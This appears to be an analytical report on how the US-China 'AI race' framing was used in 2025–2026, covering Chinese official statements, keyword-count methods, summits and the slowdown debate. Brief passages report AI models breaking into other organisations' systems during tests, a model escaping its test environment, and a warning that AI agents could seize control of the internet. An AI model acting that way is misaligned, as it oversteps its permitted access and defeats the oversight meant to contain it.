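During the March 2026 legislative session, which took up the Five-Year Plan, *People's Daily* printed a long article by Miao Wei, a former industry minister. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (Tracking People's Daily, 2026) gives the article in Chinese and English. Miao described AI as competition among companies and among countries. The Chinese emphasizes competition among countries more than the translation does, because Miao introduced it with 更是 ("even more so").

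Miao said that China had used open-source models to catch up and overtake (赶超), and that it now shared a "globally leading" position with the United States. He thought the two countries had taken different paths with different strengths, and that China was better at using AI on a large scale. He also wrote of fighting an AI "team competition" (团体赛, a sporting term), in which Chinese companies and universities would jointly develop the chips and software that American firms still controlled.

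Like many American speakers, Miao cited the rival country's efforts to support his requests. He reported that four American companies planned capital spending of about $650 billion for 2026, whereas leading Chinese AI firms had generally spent around 100 billion yuan each in 2025 and the state's AI investment fund totalled about 60 billion yuan. He then asked for easier stock market listings, more specialised funds and new kinds of bank loan. He used the competition frame to motivate action, but he spoke like an industrial planner and did not predict disaster if China came second.

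The same edition of *People's Daily* carried remarks by Zhang Xiaogang, a military spokesman, on the Five-Year Plan for the armed forces. The defence budget was to grow by 6.9 percent to 1.94 trillion yuan, and the first item in his list of its uses included "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for adopting AI. Zhang warned at length about Taiwan and outside interference but did not describe an AI race. Miao discussed AI almost entirely as a matter of industry and regulation, and neither man connected its economic and military uses.

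Some articles for Chinese readers emphasised rivalry more openly. In 2025 Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times, published an article calling large AI models the focus of a strategic contest (博弈) among great powers. It accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over everything from chip design to model training. The English-language editorial on DeepSeek had also accused Washington of trying to monopolise technology, but it ended with proposals for cooperation. Two articles are too few to show that the paper was systematically tougher in Chinese.

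### 794 speeches at the United Nations

The largest count of Chinese official language from this period covers diplomats' speeches at the UN. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Łódź in Poland, is based on 794 Chinese-language texts of speeches delivered in 2024 and 2025 on all subjects. The researchers took the texts from the website of China's UN mission and used text-analysis software to mark passages on seven themes. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 marked passages, or 3.8 percent, while development accounted for a third.

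They then counted how often passages about AI were also marked with another theme. The last column below, roughly calculated from their totals, shows how the 412 links would have been distributed if diplomats had linked AI to each theme in proportion to how often they raised that theme.

| Theme | Marked passages | Links with AI | Links expected by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2,764 | 165 | 140 |
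| Governance | 645 | 121 | 33 |
| Security | 1,930 | 54 | 98 |
| Society | 1,939 | 36 | 98 |
| Economy | 619 | 29 | 31 |
| Hegemony and the West | 232 | 7 | 12 |

Development comes first mainly because Chinese diplomats mention it so often. Governance is more distinctive, with nearly four times as many links as its frequency would predict. Security has about half as many as predicted, which fits a government that would rather discuss rules and training courses than AI weapons.

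The low figure for hegemony means less by itself, since diplomats seldom raised that theme at all. But the researchers also repeated the count with all references to the United States included in the theme. This expanded it to 648 passages, which would predict about 31 links with AI, but they found eight. Chinese diplomats mentioned the United States fairly often at the UN, but hardly ever in a passage about AI.

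They could still criticise Washington without naming it. In a December 2024 speech quoted in the brief, the ambassador Fu Cong attacked "small circles", "decoupling" and rules that a few countries impose on others. Any listener would have known whom he meant, but a coding scheme based on explicit references to hegemony or the West might miss such criticism. The brief does not list the words that counted towards each theme. Its text and table also give different sizes for the hegemony category, 196 passages in one and 232 in the other, and at one point the text gives 415. The 415 may be the number of references to the United States, since 232 and 415 add up to almost exactly 648.

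Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found that the diplomats did not discuss surveillance inside China, data governance or cross-border data flows, and said little about how anyone would enforce the principles that China proposed. They describe the vagueness as deliberate, because terms such as "people-centred" attract developing countries without binding China to anything. This may be right, but speeches at the UN are often vague, and the brief has no sample of another country's speeches for comparison.

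The study also offers little evidence about DeepSeek's effect, because it does not separate the figures for 2024 from those for 2025 and quotes only speeches from 2024, before R1 came out. Those speeches already contained the appeals to openness and equal access that Guo repeated in February 2025, so the foreign ministry seems to have fitted DeepSeek into an existing argument.

### "Encircling the cities from the countryside"

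Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, described the same policy of open models much less gently. His essay *China's AI Strategy* appeared in a university journal in September 2025, and the newsletter Sinification published a translation. Di compares the release of free Chinese models to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's strategy of building strength in rural areas before attacking the centres of power. The cities are the American companies that keep their models closed, and the countryside is the rest of the world.

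Di writes that Americans pursue AI as Daoists once pursued immortality, hoping that a general model will suddenly become godlike and win the contest for them. Chinese companies, in his view, work more like craftsmen, improving AI for mines, ports and hospitals. He doubts that the American breakthrough will come and expects an investment bubble to burst before 2031. His argument is close to Loke's account of Beijing's thinking, but more colourful.

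But Di does describe a contest with a winner, and part of the essay is about how to win it. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he argues that whichever country's AI absorbs their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore argues that China should use subsidies, loans and "diplomatic pressure" to spread its AI, with a "land-grabbing" (跑马圈地) mentality and "even at a loss if necessary". The exports he lists include self-driving cars, household robots and "military operational systems".

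Di also applies Mao's military vocabulary to chips. He wrote that American "strategic offensives" since 2017 had led to a "strategic stalemate", and he expected China to begin a "strategic counterattack" within five years, a sequence that echoes the stages of Mao's theory of protracted war. Di does not use the phrase "arms race", so a search for it would miss one of the most military descriptions of AI rivalry by a Chinese author in this period.

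He is not an official, though according to Sinification he often talks with officials at the foreign ministry and other government bodies. His essay shows what a well-connected scholar could publish in China, and perhaps what some officials were hearing, but it isn't evidence that Beijing adopted his strategy. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote in her introduction to the translation that the competition he urged was already starting. She also noted that Washington had begun promoting American AI exports, so both governments were courting the same countries.

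Wang Yi had offered those countries a share in the benefits of Chinese innovation, and Di wanted to secure them as a market. A free model can serve both purposes, but it helps Di's less than he suggests. People who run an open model on their own computers don't have to send data to China or pay the developer. To gather the data and income that Di considers decisive, Chinese companies would also have to persuade foreigners to use their apps, cloud services and machines.

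## Summits and the slowdown debate, May to December 2026

Four months after a House committee held a hearing on winning the "AI Arms Race", Donald Trump went to Beijing and agreed with Xi Jinping that their governments should hold talks about AI. The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On 19 May, a few days after Trump's visit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

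Specialists expected modest results. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing, a way to communicate about AI incidents, and talks about terminology. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* summarised a Reuters story in which Paul Triolo, who had read Xi's 2025 Politburo session as "game on for AI supremacy", said the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The two governments later could not agree on what to call the technology.

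In June a *People's Daily* commentary called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" or rival spheres of influence (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). It accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and of trying to "weaponise" AI through limits on investment, chips and cloud computing. The complaints were old, and Wang Yi had rejected a technological "iron curtain" in March 2025. But the commentary accepted that the two countries would compete over AI while they cooperated.

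"Iron Curtain" is a Cold War term, so a strict coder would have to count its appearance in the Communist Party's main newspaper as a criticising use of arms race language.

### One answer in two languages

The foreign ministry's briefing on 5 June shows how much a count can depend on the language of the text. A reporter cited a view in Western media that the global AI race (人工智能竞赛) had become a Chinese-American struggle for hegemony (中美争霸), which might worsen confrontation between rival camps (阵营对抗). The reporter added that Chinese and American companies had recently started joint projects in large models and robotics, and asked for China's view.

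In Xinhua's Chinese report, Mao Ning's answer repeats neither "race" nor "struggle for hegemony". She called AI a new problem that humanity had to face together, and said that it did not belong to major powers alone and should certainly not slide into 竞争对抗. The phrase combines 竞争 ("competition") and 对抗 ("confrontation"). Chinese does not need an "and" between them, so she could have been rejecting both, or only competition that becomes confrontation.

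Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) translates her as saying that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". This removes the ambiguity, and "rivalry" is milder than 对抗. The article also turns the "new problem" into "a new frontier for all humanity", which sounds more like an opportunity. Global Times' search-engine summary translates the same Chinese phrase as "competition and confrontation", but the article itself attributes those words to an unnamed Chinese expert.

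The English article leaves out the reporter's question. The table below is a hand count of the headline and text of each article.

| Search term | Chinese report | English report |
|---|---|---|
| 竞赛 / "race" | 2 (headline, reporter) | 1 (an economist) |
| 争霸 / "hegemony" | 2 (headline, reporter) | 0 |
| 竞争 / "competition" | 2 (Mao, paraphrased and quoted) | 1 (unnamed expert) |
| 对抗 / "confrontation" | 3 (Mao twice, reporter once) | 1 (unnamed expert) |
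| "rivalry" | No single equivalent | 6 (Mao three times, Global Times twice, the economist once) |
| 军备竞赛 / "arms race" | 0 | 0 |

A search for the Chinese terms for "race" and "struggle for hegemony" would return four matches in a report about a foreign ministry briefing, none of them in the ministry's own words. An English search for "race" would find only a remark by Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI research institute, about how Western media describe the subject. If the search included links to other articles, it would return two more matches, because the Global Times page links to older articles with "AI race" in their headlines.

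CSET's 2021 study required a rivalry word within 20 characters of "AI", a rule that would also give different results for the two versions of Mao's sentence. The English version would not match, because 77 characters separate "AI" from "rivalry". The article would still count, but only because Global Times wrote "China-US AI rivalry" in its own voice. The Chinese version would match, because 13 characters separate 人工智能 ("AI") from 竞争 ("competition"). A researcher who used the same limit for both languages would tend to find more rivalry in Chinese simply because Chinese writing is more compact.

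### Essays against the race metaphor

Chinese state outlets published several longer criticisms of the framing that summer and autumn. In August, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote an essay, titled *Beyond the AI race* (2026) on the university's site, for China Watch, a think tank run by China Daily. Xiao argues that "Who is winning the AI race?" is an important but incomplete question, because it leaves out what kind of future countries are trying to build. Xiao describes one vision of AI as a strategic asset, to be protected with export controls and alliances, and another of AI as a public good for all countries. Xiao places China's training programmes and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in the second vision.

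The division is too simple, since Beijing told officials in its own 2017 plan to "seize the strategic initiative" in AI. It is also easier for Xiao to dismiss the race when China is doing well in it. Xiao opens with Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, as a sign that China is "no longer merely catching up", and later calls the country "a rising global AI leader".

In late September, the state weekly *Beijing Review* published a more theoretical criticism by Edemilson Paraná, an outside contributor. The essay, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), therefore shows what the magazine was willing to print, not what the government thought. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real but says that talk of a race is "not politically neutral". If each country assumes the other will exploit any restraint, both will speed up. American restrictions then push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress convinces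 Washington that it needs more restrictions, even if neither government wanted this.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made much the same argument in 2018, before the broad chip controls existed. Paraná can cite events from the eight years since then that fit the argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the two governments have conflicting interests and would have restricted and copied each other whether or not anyone called it a race. Paraná's example of race language comes from OpenAI, which has said that the United States "can and must win". Di Dongsheng's 2025 essay on encircling the American companies would have been a good Chinese example.

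People's Daily Online (2026) published a more combative article on 25 June, based on interviews with Chinese academics. It said that talk of a "China AI threat" was the old "China threat" story in a new form. Its main example was Build American AI, an American group that, according to a journalist, was paying for an influencer campaign to promote American AI and present China's as a danger. That autumn, the Washington Examiner reported that Ted Cruz and other US lawmakers feared China was secretly turning Americans against AI to win the race. Both accusations make public opinion about AI part of the contest and give people on each side a reason to distrust criticism of their own industry.

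### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September Americans argued about whether to slow AI development, and both sides cited China. AI companies had just published alarming information about their own systems. On 1 September OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

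On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, he warned that large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within a year if researchers did not agree on a slower pace. He said a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines.

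According to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their companies' lead. He argued that the chip controls make the slowdown possible, because the further behind China is, the more time American companies can spend on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner had used the same point in 2024 to support going faster.

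But Amodei also needs China's help. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked the Associated Press what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. Chinese leaders have little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep them behind. Amodei could reply that they face the risks too, whoever is ahead.

Trump rejected calls for a slowdown the next day. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", and compared critics of AI to "very negative forces". He described AI as a race without using the word. Chen's article for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, adds it by paraphrasing Trump as talking about whoever wins "the AI race". A search for that phrase would therefore find his remark in Global Times but not in the Associated Press.

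The same day, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said he wanted some safety measures but that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and that losing the American edge over China would be a "national security threat". Amodei wanted to slow down and Trump did not, but both judged how cautious the country could be by the size of its lead over China.

Guo Jiakun replied for the foreign ministry on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would help nobody and harm efforts to govern AI. State media were harsher. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to contain China. The editorial focused on the chip restrictions, which fit that description better than his call for cooperation does but were only part of his argument.

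The headline of Chen's article, published a day later, attributed the phrase "US AI race mind-set" to Chinese experts, but neither of the two experts quoted in the article uses the word "race". Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that fear of China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside, and criticised a "winner-takes-all approach". Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that the United States could not hold back China's progress, which is closer to a boast than a criticism of racing.

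Beijing and Washington were also arguing that month about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American models this way. China's commerce ministry said that many companies used the method and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

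### The September summit and "super intelligence"

The first AI talks under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of the two countries' trade consultations. Officials who negotiate tariffs were therefore also discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), although these controls matter more to the Chinese AI industry than any other trade restriction.

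Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese summary, Xi says that both countries are major AI powers, that "the two sides compete, and can cooperate even more" (双方有竞争，更可以合作), and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He also speaks of "healthy competition" (良性竞争) in the overall relationship between the two countries.

Xi was more willing to acknowledge competition with the United States than Mao Ning had been in October 2022, and more direct than in the published summary of his 2018 remarks, which did not name the country. His 2026 wording also supports the narrower reading of Mao's answer in June, that China objects to confrontation but tolerates competition.

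After the visit, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House listed both but called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

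Beijing did not confirm this. On 26 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the American change from 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") to 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). The spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that the parties could continue to discuss the matter and seek consensus, the Beijing News reported. The spokesperson used 人工智能 in the answer. Because the spokesperson described consensus as something still to be sought, the White House had probably presented Chinese politeness as agreement.

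Trump's term makes some familiar phrases ambiguous. Speakers in Congress had treated superintelligence as the finish line of the race. If officials call every AI system "super intelligence", a "race for super intelligence" could mean a race to build something unprecedented or ordinary competition between chatbot companies. The new name also makes the framing harder to count after September 2026, because most existing searches keep only texts that mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and would discard an American speech that used only "SI".

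### An ambassador and a think tank

Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, gave the clearest official rejection of an arms race in an interview with *Newsweek* at the end of September. He said the two countries needed "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race". He also repeated Xi's line about competition and cooperation almost word for word, and borrowed "iron curtain" and "new frontier" from the *People's Daily* commentary. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), a repost of a Washington Examiner report, quotes these remarks.

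Xie did accept one kind of race. He said that relations should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" that one side wins and the other loses. The phrase probably reflects the Chinese idiom 你追我赶, in which people spur each other on by taking turns to chase. In English, catching up implies that somebody is ahead, but Xie's race has no loser. A keyword search would find both "race" and "arms race" in the interview, but a coder would have to read the sentences to see that Xie approved of the first and rejected the second.

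He also made a point in China's favor, saying that when an AI model in the United States escaped from its test environment in July, a Chinese open model "came to the rescue". In the report, his objection to the race framing comes after an introduction in which the two countries "race to dominate" the technology.

Victor Gao sounded much tougher at a conference in Malaysia in early September. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and suggested that China's control of rare earths, which many weapons and electronic goods need, could limit how the United States used AI. He also said China would keep strengthening its own position.

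Gao is not an official but vice-president of a Beijing think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation. The headline nevertheless reads "China warns US against technological dominance" and includes the phrase "arms race", which does not appear in Gao's quoted words. An ambassador speaks for his government and has to clear his language with it, whereas a commentator at a conference can threaten to use rare earths without committing Beijing to anything. Counting Xie and Gao as two Chinese voices of equal weight would make official policy look more divided than it was.

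Gao's sentence overlaps with the official position. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "technological monopolies", and the commerce ministry used similar language in September 2026. But official texts normally describe such dominance as unfair, while Gao promised to prevent it, which frames the issue as a contest.

### Shenzhen and the November talks

In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. The tone was softer than "whoever wins AI, wins", but he had already mentioned guardrails in September, so the change was small. His condition also made the acceptable amount of regulation depend on what China was doing, so a rule that was sensible one year could become unacceptable the next, depending on the latest Chinese model.

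Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the coming talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had announced a date or said what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, feared that without shared answers one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

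Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. They talked for an hour, and Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while they were both in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

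News coverage gave the two presidents the same roles as in September, when the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) repeated the contrast. Both headlines are accurate about the speeches. Trump opposed global rules in Shenzhen, and Xi asked the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control. But Bessent had made the more specific proposals for the dialogue, and China's published summary of the dialogue did not mention checks before release.

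Bessent also reported the most concrete result of the Shenzhen meeting. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start an attack. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

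Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. His position resembles Mark Beall's 2025 advice to Congress to compete hard with China and talk to it about a narrow set of dangers. Unlike Ambassador Xie, who wanted cooperation to replace some of the restrictions, Bessent wanted both cooperation and restrictions.

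By early December, neither government seems to have reported that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place, and nothing suggests that the incident channel was working. Brookings, a Washington think tank, scheduled a public discussion for 23 November titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting that year.

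## Explanations for the spread of the framing

When Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", Americans had been using the same idea for about a decade to ask for money, lighter regulation and chip controls. Writers on the subject give four main reasons for its spread: technology companies profit from it, the rivalry is real, Americans have long feared Asian technology, and members of Congress find it useful. All four could be partly true, but looking at when each began helps in judging how much it explains. The long-standing fear of Asian technology, for example, can't by itself explain why people started talking about an AI race in the 2010s.

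### Company interest

Yi-Ling Liu makes the fullest case against the companies in the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley "sold" Washington the race. The article draws on "When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation is concerned with catastrophic risks, so it may well favour regulation. However, Liu discloses the connection and names CSET and RAND, which Coefficient Giving has also funded, among the groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's policy.

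All the examples in the table come from Liu's article.

| Date | Speaker | Claim about China | Request or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, as *The New Yorker* later reported | It had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
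| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | California's bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of SB 1047, which required safety tests for powerful models |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for the new president |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions of China in one submission | Faster data centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

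Companies tended to use the argument when a government decision was near. Zuckerberg was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on Facebook users. OpenAI was responding to a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. This timing is consistent with companies bringing up China mainly to influence policy. But Liu was looking for cases in which companies mentioned China, and a fair test would also need the hearings and submissions in which they didn't.

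Zuckerberg's testimony was also less hostile to regulation than the quotation suggests. He told the Senate that Facebook would extend the controls that European law requires for face recognition to the whole world, whatever Congress decided (CNN transcript, 2018). He was still making the competitive argument in an August 2026 essay, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, in which he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

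Wang's slogan is arms race language. It filled a page of *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration, almost a week before stocks fell over DeepSeek's R1 model, so it was probably not a response to the sell-off. Scale AI already had a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense, and Wang had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Believing in the race and wanting to sell to the Pentagon would both have led him to use this language, and his words can't show which mattered more to him.

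Self-interest is easiest to see in OpenAI's request on copyright. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes the company's argument that limits on using copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race to AGI. Such limits would directly cost OpenAI money but would affect national security much less directly. Liu found that every policy proposal in the submission invoked China.

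OpenAI and Google would both gain from lighter rules, but Google used milder language in its response to the same White House request. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's reference to a "global AI competition". A company's interest in lighter rules may therefore explain why it mentions rivalry, but not how harshly it does so.

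The companies also have different interests. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, whereas Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by sharing its technology. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls, which the race had helped to justify, so it argued over what winning meant. It may have judged that by then nobody in Washington would listen to a company that denied there was a race.

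Companies had many opportunities to make their case. In the six Senate oversight hearings that Leach studied, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and some of the stories told there made other approaches to regulation seem impractical or even anti-American. But the senators chose the witnesses, and a study of themes can't show whether the testimony changed anyone's mind.

Company interest is least convincing as an explanation of how the framing began. Liu's earliest example is from 2017, a year after Ted Cruz warned the Senate about ceding leadership to China. The share of AI news that used CSET's competition frame had already peaked in 2015, though that frame also includes rivalry between companies.

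### A real rivalry

Many people who use the arms race framing think it fits the facts. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, argues that the country that leads in an era's main technologies tends to set that era's rules. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Ferguson worries about both, so people who believe the race is real don't always welcome it.

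Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) gives a longer defence and compares the AI competition with the nuclear arms race and the space race. Drexel argues that AI could change how countries fight, how governments control their citizens, how people alter human genes and how disasters spread. He rates the chances of US-Chinese cooperation in these areas from "negligible" to "medium-low". Because he expects so little cooperation from Beijing, he thinks even a tie would be dangerous, since two equal rivals would push each other towards lower ethical standards. He therefore wants the largest possible American lead and says the competition is "unavoidably already underway".

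"Already underway" is much easier to defend than "unavoidably". The comparison with nuclear weapons also partly undermines Drexel's advice, since he acknowledges the American nuclear advantage was very short-lived and ended in decades of stalemate. If a lead in AI were equally brief, the United States would still need some agreement with China afterwards.

The timing supports this explanation better than it supports the others. Eric Schmidt gave his "Sputnik" speech less than four months after China published its 2017 plan, and senators were talking about Sputnik within about a week of R1's release. Even in his 2016 warning, Cruz cited a newspaper report about Chinese internet companies, so he was describing real competitors. A real rivalry also helps explain why Chinese officers wrote about the need to catch up, even though Silicon Valley was not lobbying them.

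The 2015 peak is harder to explain this way, since it came before China's 2017 plan. Rivalry alone also does not determine which terms people use. At the June 2025 hearing, Thomas Mahnken spoke of a "competition" and others of a "new Cold War".

Officials also chose which danger to emphasise. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that early work in Washington, around 2021 and 2022, aimed to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general, but the concern then became that China in particular might misuse AI or reach AGI first. If Triolo is right, part of the AGI race story took shape among officials and their advisers before ChatGPT made AGI a popular subject. Like Liu's account of the same period, his describes what officials thought more than what they said in public.

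### Older fears of Asian technology

Americans worried about Asian technology long before China had an AI industry. In the 1980s they feared competition from Japan, whose carmakers were taking customers from American companies. Scholars use the term "techno-Orientalism" for portrayals of Asians as both backward and threateningly good with machines.

The research fellow who collected headlines for the AI Now Institute's timeline argues that talk of an AI arms race revives these fears. In this account, American coverage often treats the rivalry as an irreconcilable clash of civilisations rather than a dispute between two governments. It portrays Chinese competitors as devious and brutal, and casts suspicion on people of Chinese descent in the United States. The fellow compares the 1982 killing of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, with the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022,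 which looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions.

This explanation can account for a tone of distrust toward Chinese people, which competition alone does not require. A journalist can report that a Chinese model has overtaken an American one without suggesting that Chinese people are untrustworthy. The explanation also draws attention to Chinese American scientists, whom the language may harm and whom most of the debate about regulation and weapons leaves out.

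But these fears cannot explain the timing, because they are much older than the framing. Much of the vocabulary also comes from rivalries with Europeans. "Sputnik" and "arms race" come from the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the Manhattan Project grew out of the fear of a German bomb. American officials quoted Vladimir Putin as readily as they quoted Chinese plans.

The evidence is also limited because seven of the eight Google alerts used to build the collection contained the word "China", so they were not suited to finding how American journalists write about an equally successful rival in Europe. The best test would be to compare coverage of China with coverage of such a rival. Until someone does this, older fears are a plausible reason why some Americans found the framing easy to believe, but not an established cause of its spread.

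### Usefulness in Congress

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," and called this an open secret in Washington. Members of Congress have cited the AI race in requests ranging from coal power to apprenticeships, which suggests that many of them agree.

The framing is useful in this way only if the audience already believes in the race, so its usefulness can't explain how it began. It could explain why the framing kept spreading after 2017 and why both parties adopted it. Sacks said "China", not "AI", so some of the apparent spread of the AI framing may be an older habit of justifying policies by pointing to China.

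Invoking the race with China doesn't always work, and it failed to save the proposed ban on state regulation of AI in 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, combines this explanation with company interest. Abiri argues that companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories, and the public is inclined to see competition everywhere. His account seems to explain how the framing survived better than how it started. The rivalry with China produced the news, companies and legislators made most of the requests, and these two groups gave each other reasons to keep using the same words.

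### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is false, though he does not dispute that the two countries compete over AI. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" appeared online in May 2025 and in a book in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the superintelligence story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

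*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying it is plausible that at some point AI will let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. This is partly why he thinks the fiction is dangerous, since a government that came to believe the fiction would have a strong reason to act.

The best recent support for his description of China is *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (2026). Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy and were not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies, he said, were "running several different AI races": to make models efficient, to get people to use them, and to build them into robots, cars and other machines. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.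 Liu adds that China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and that the new Five-Year Plan contains only a promise to "explore development paths" towards it.

But Chan also says in his testimony that China's priorities partly reflect a shortage of advanced chips and capital. Chinese companies might therefore pursue AGI more seriously if they had more of both, and the heads of several already say they want to build it.

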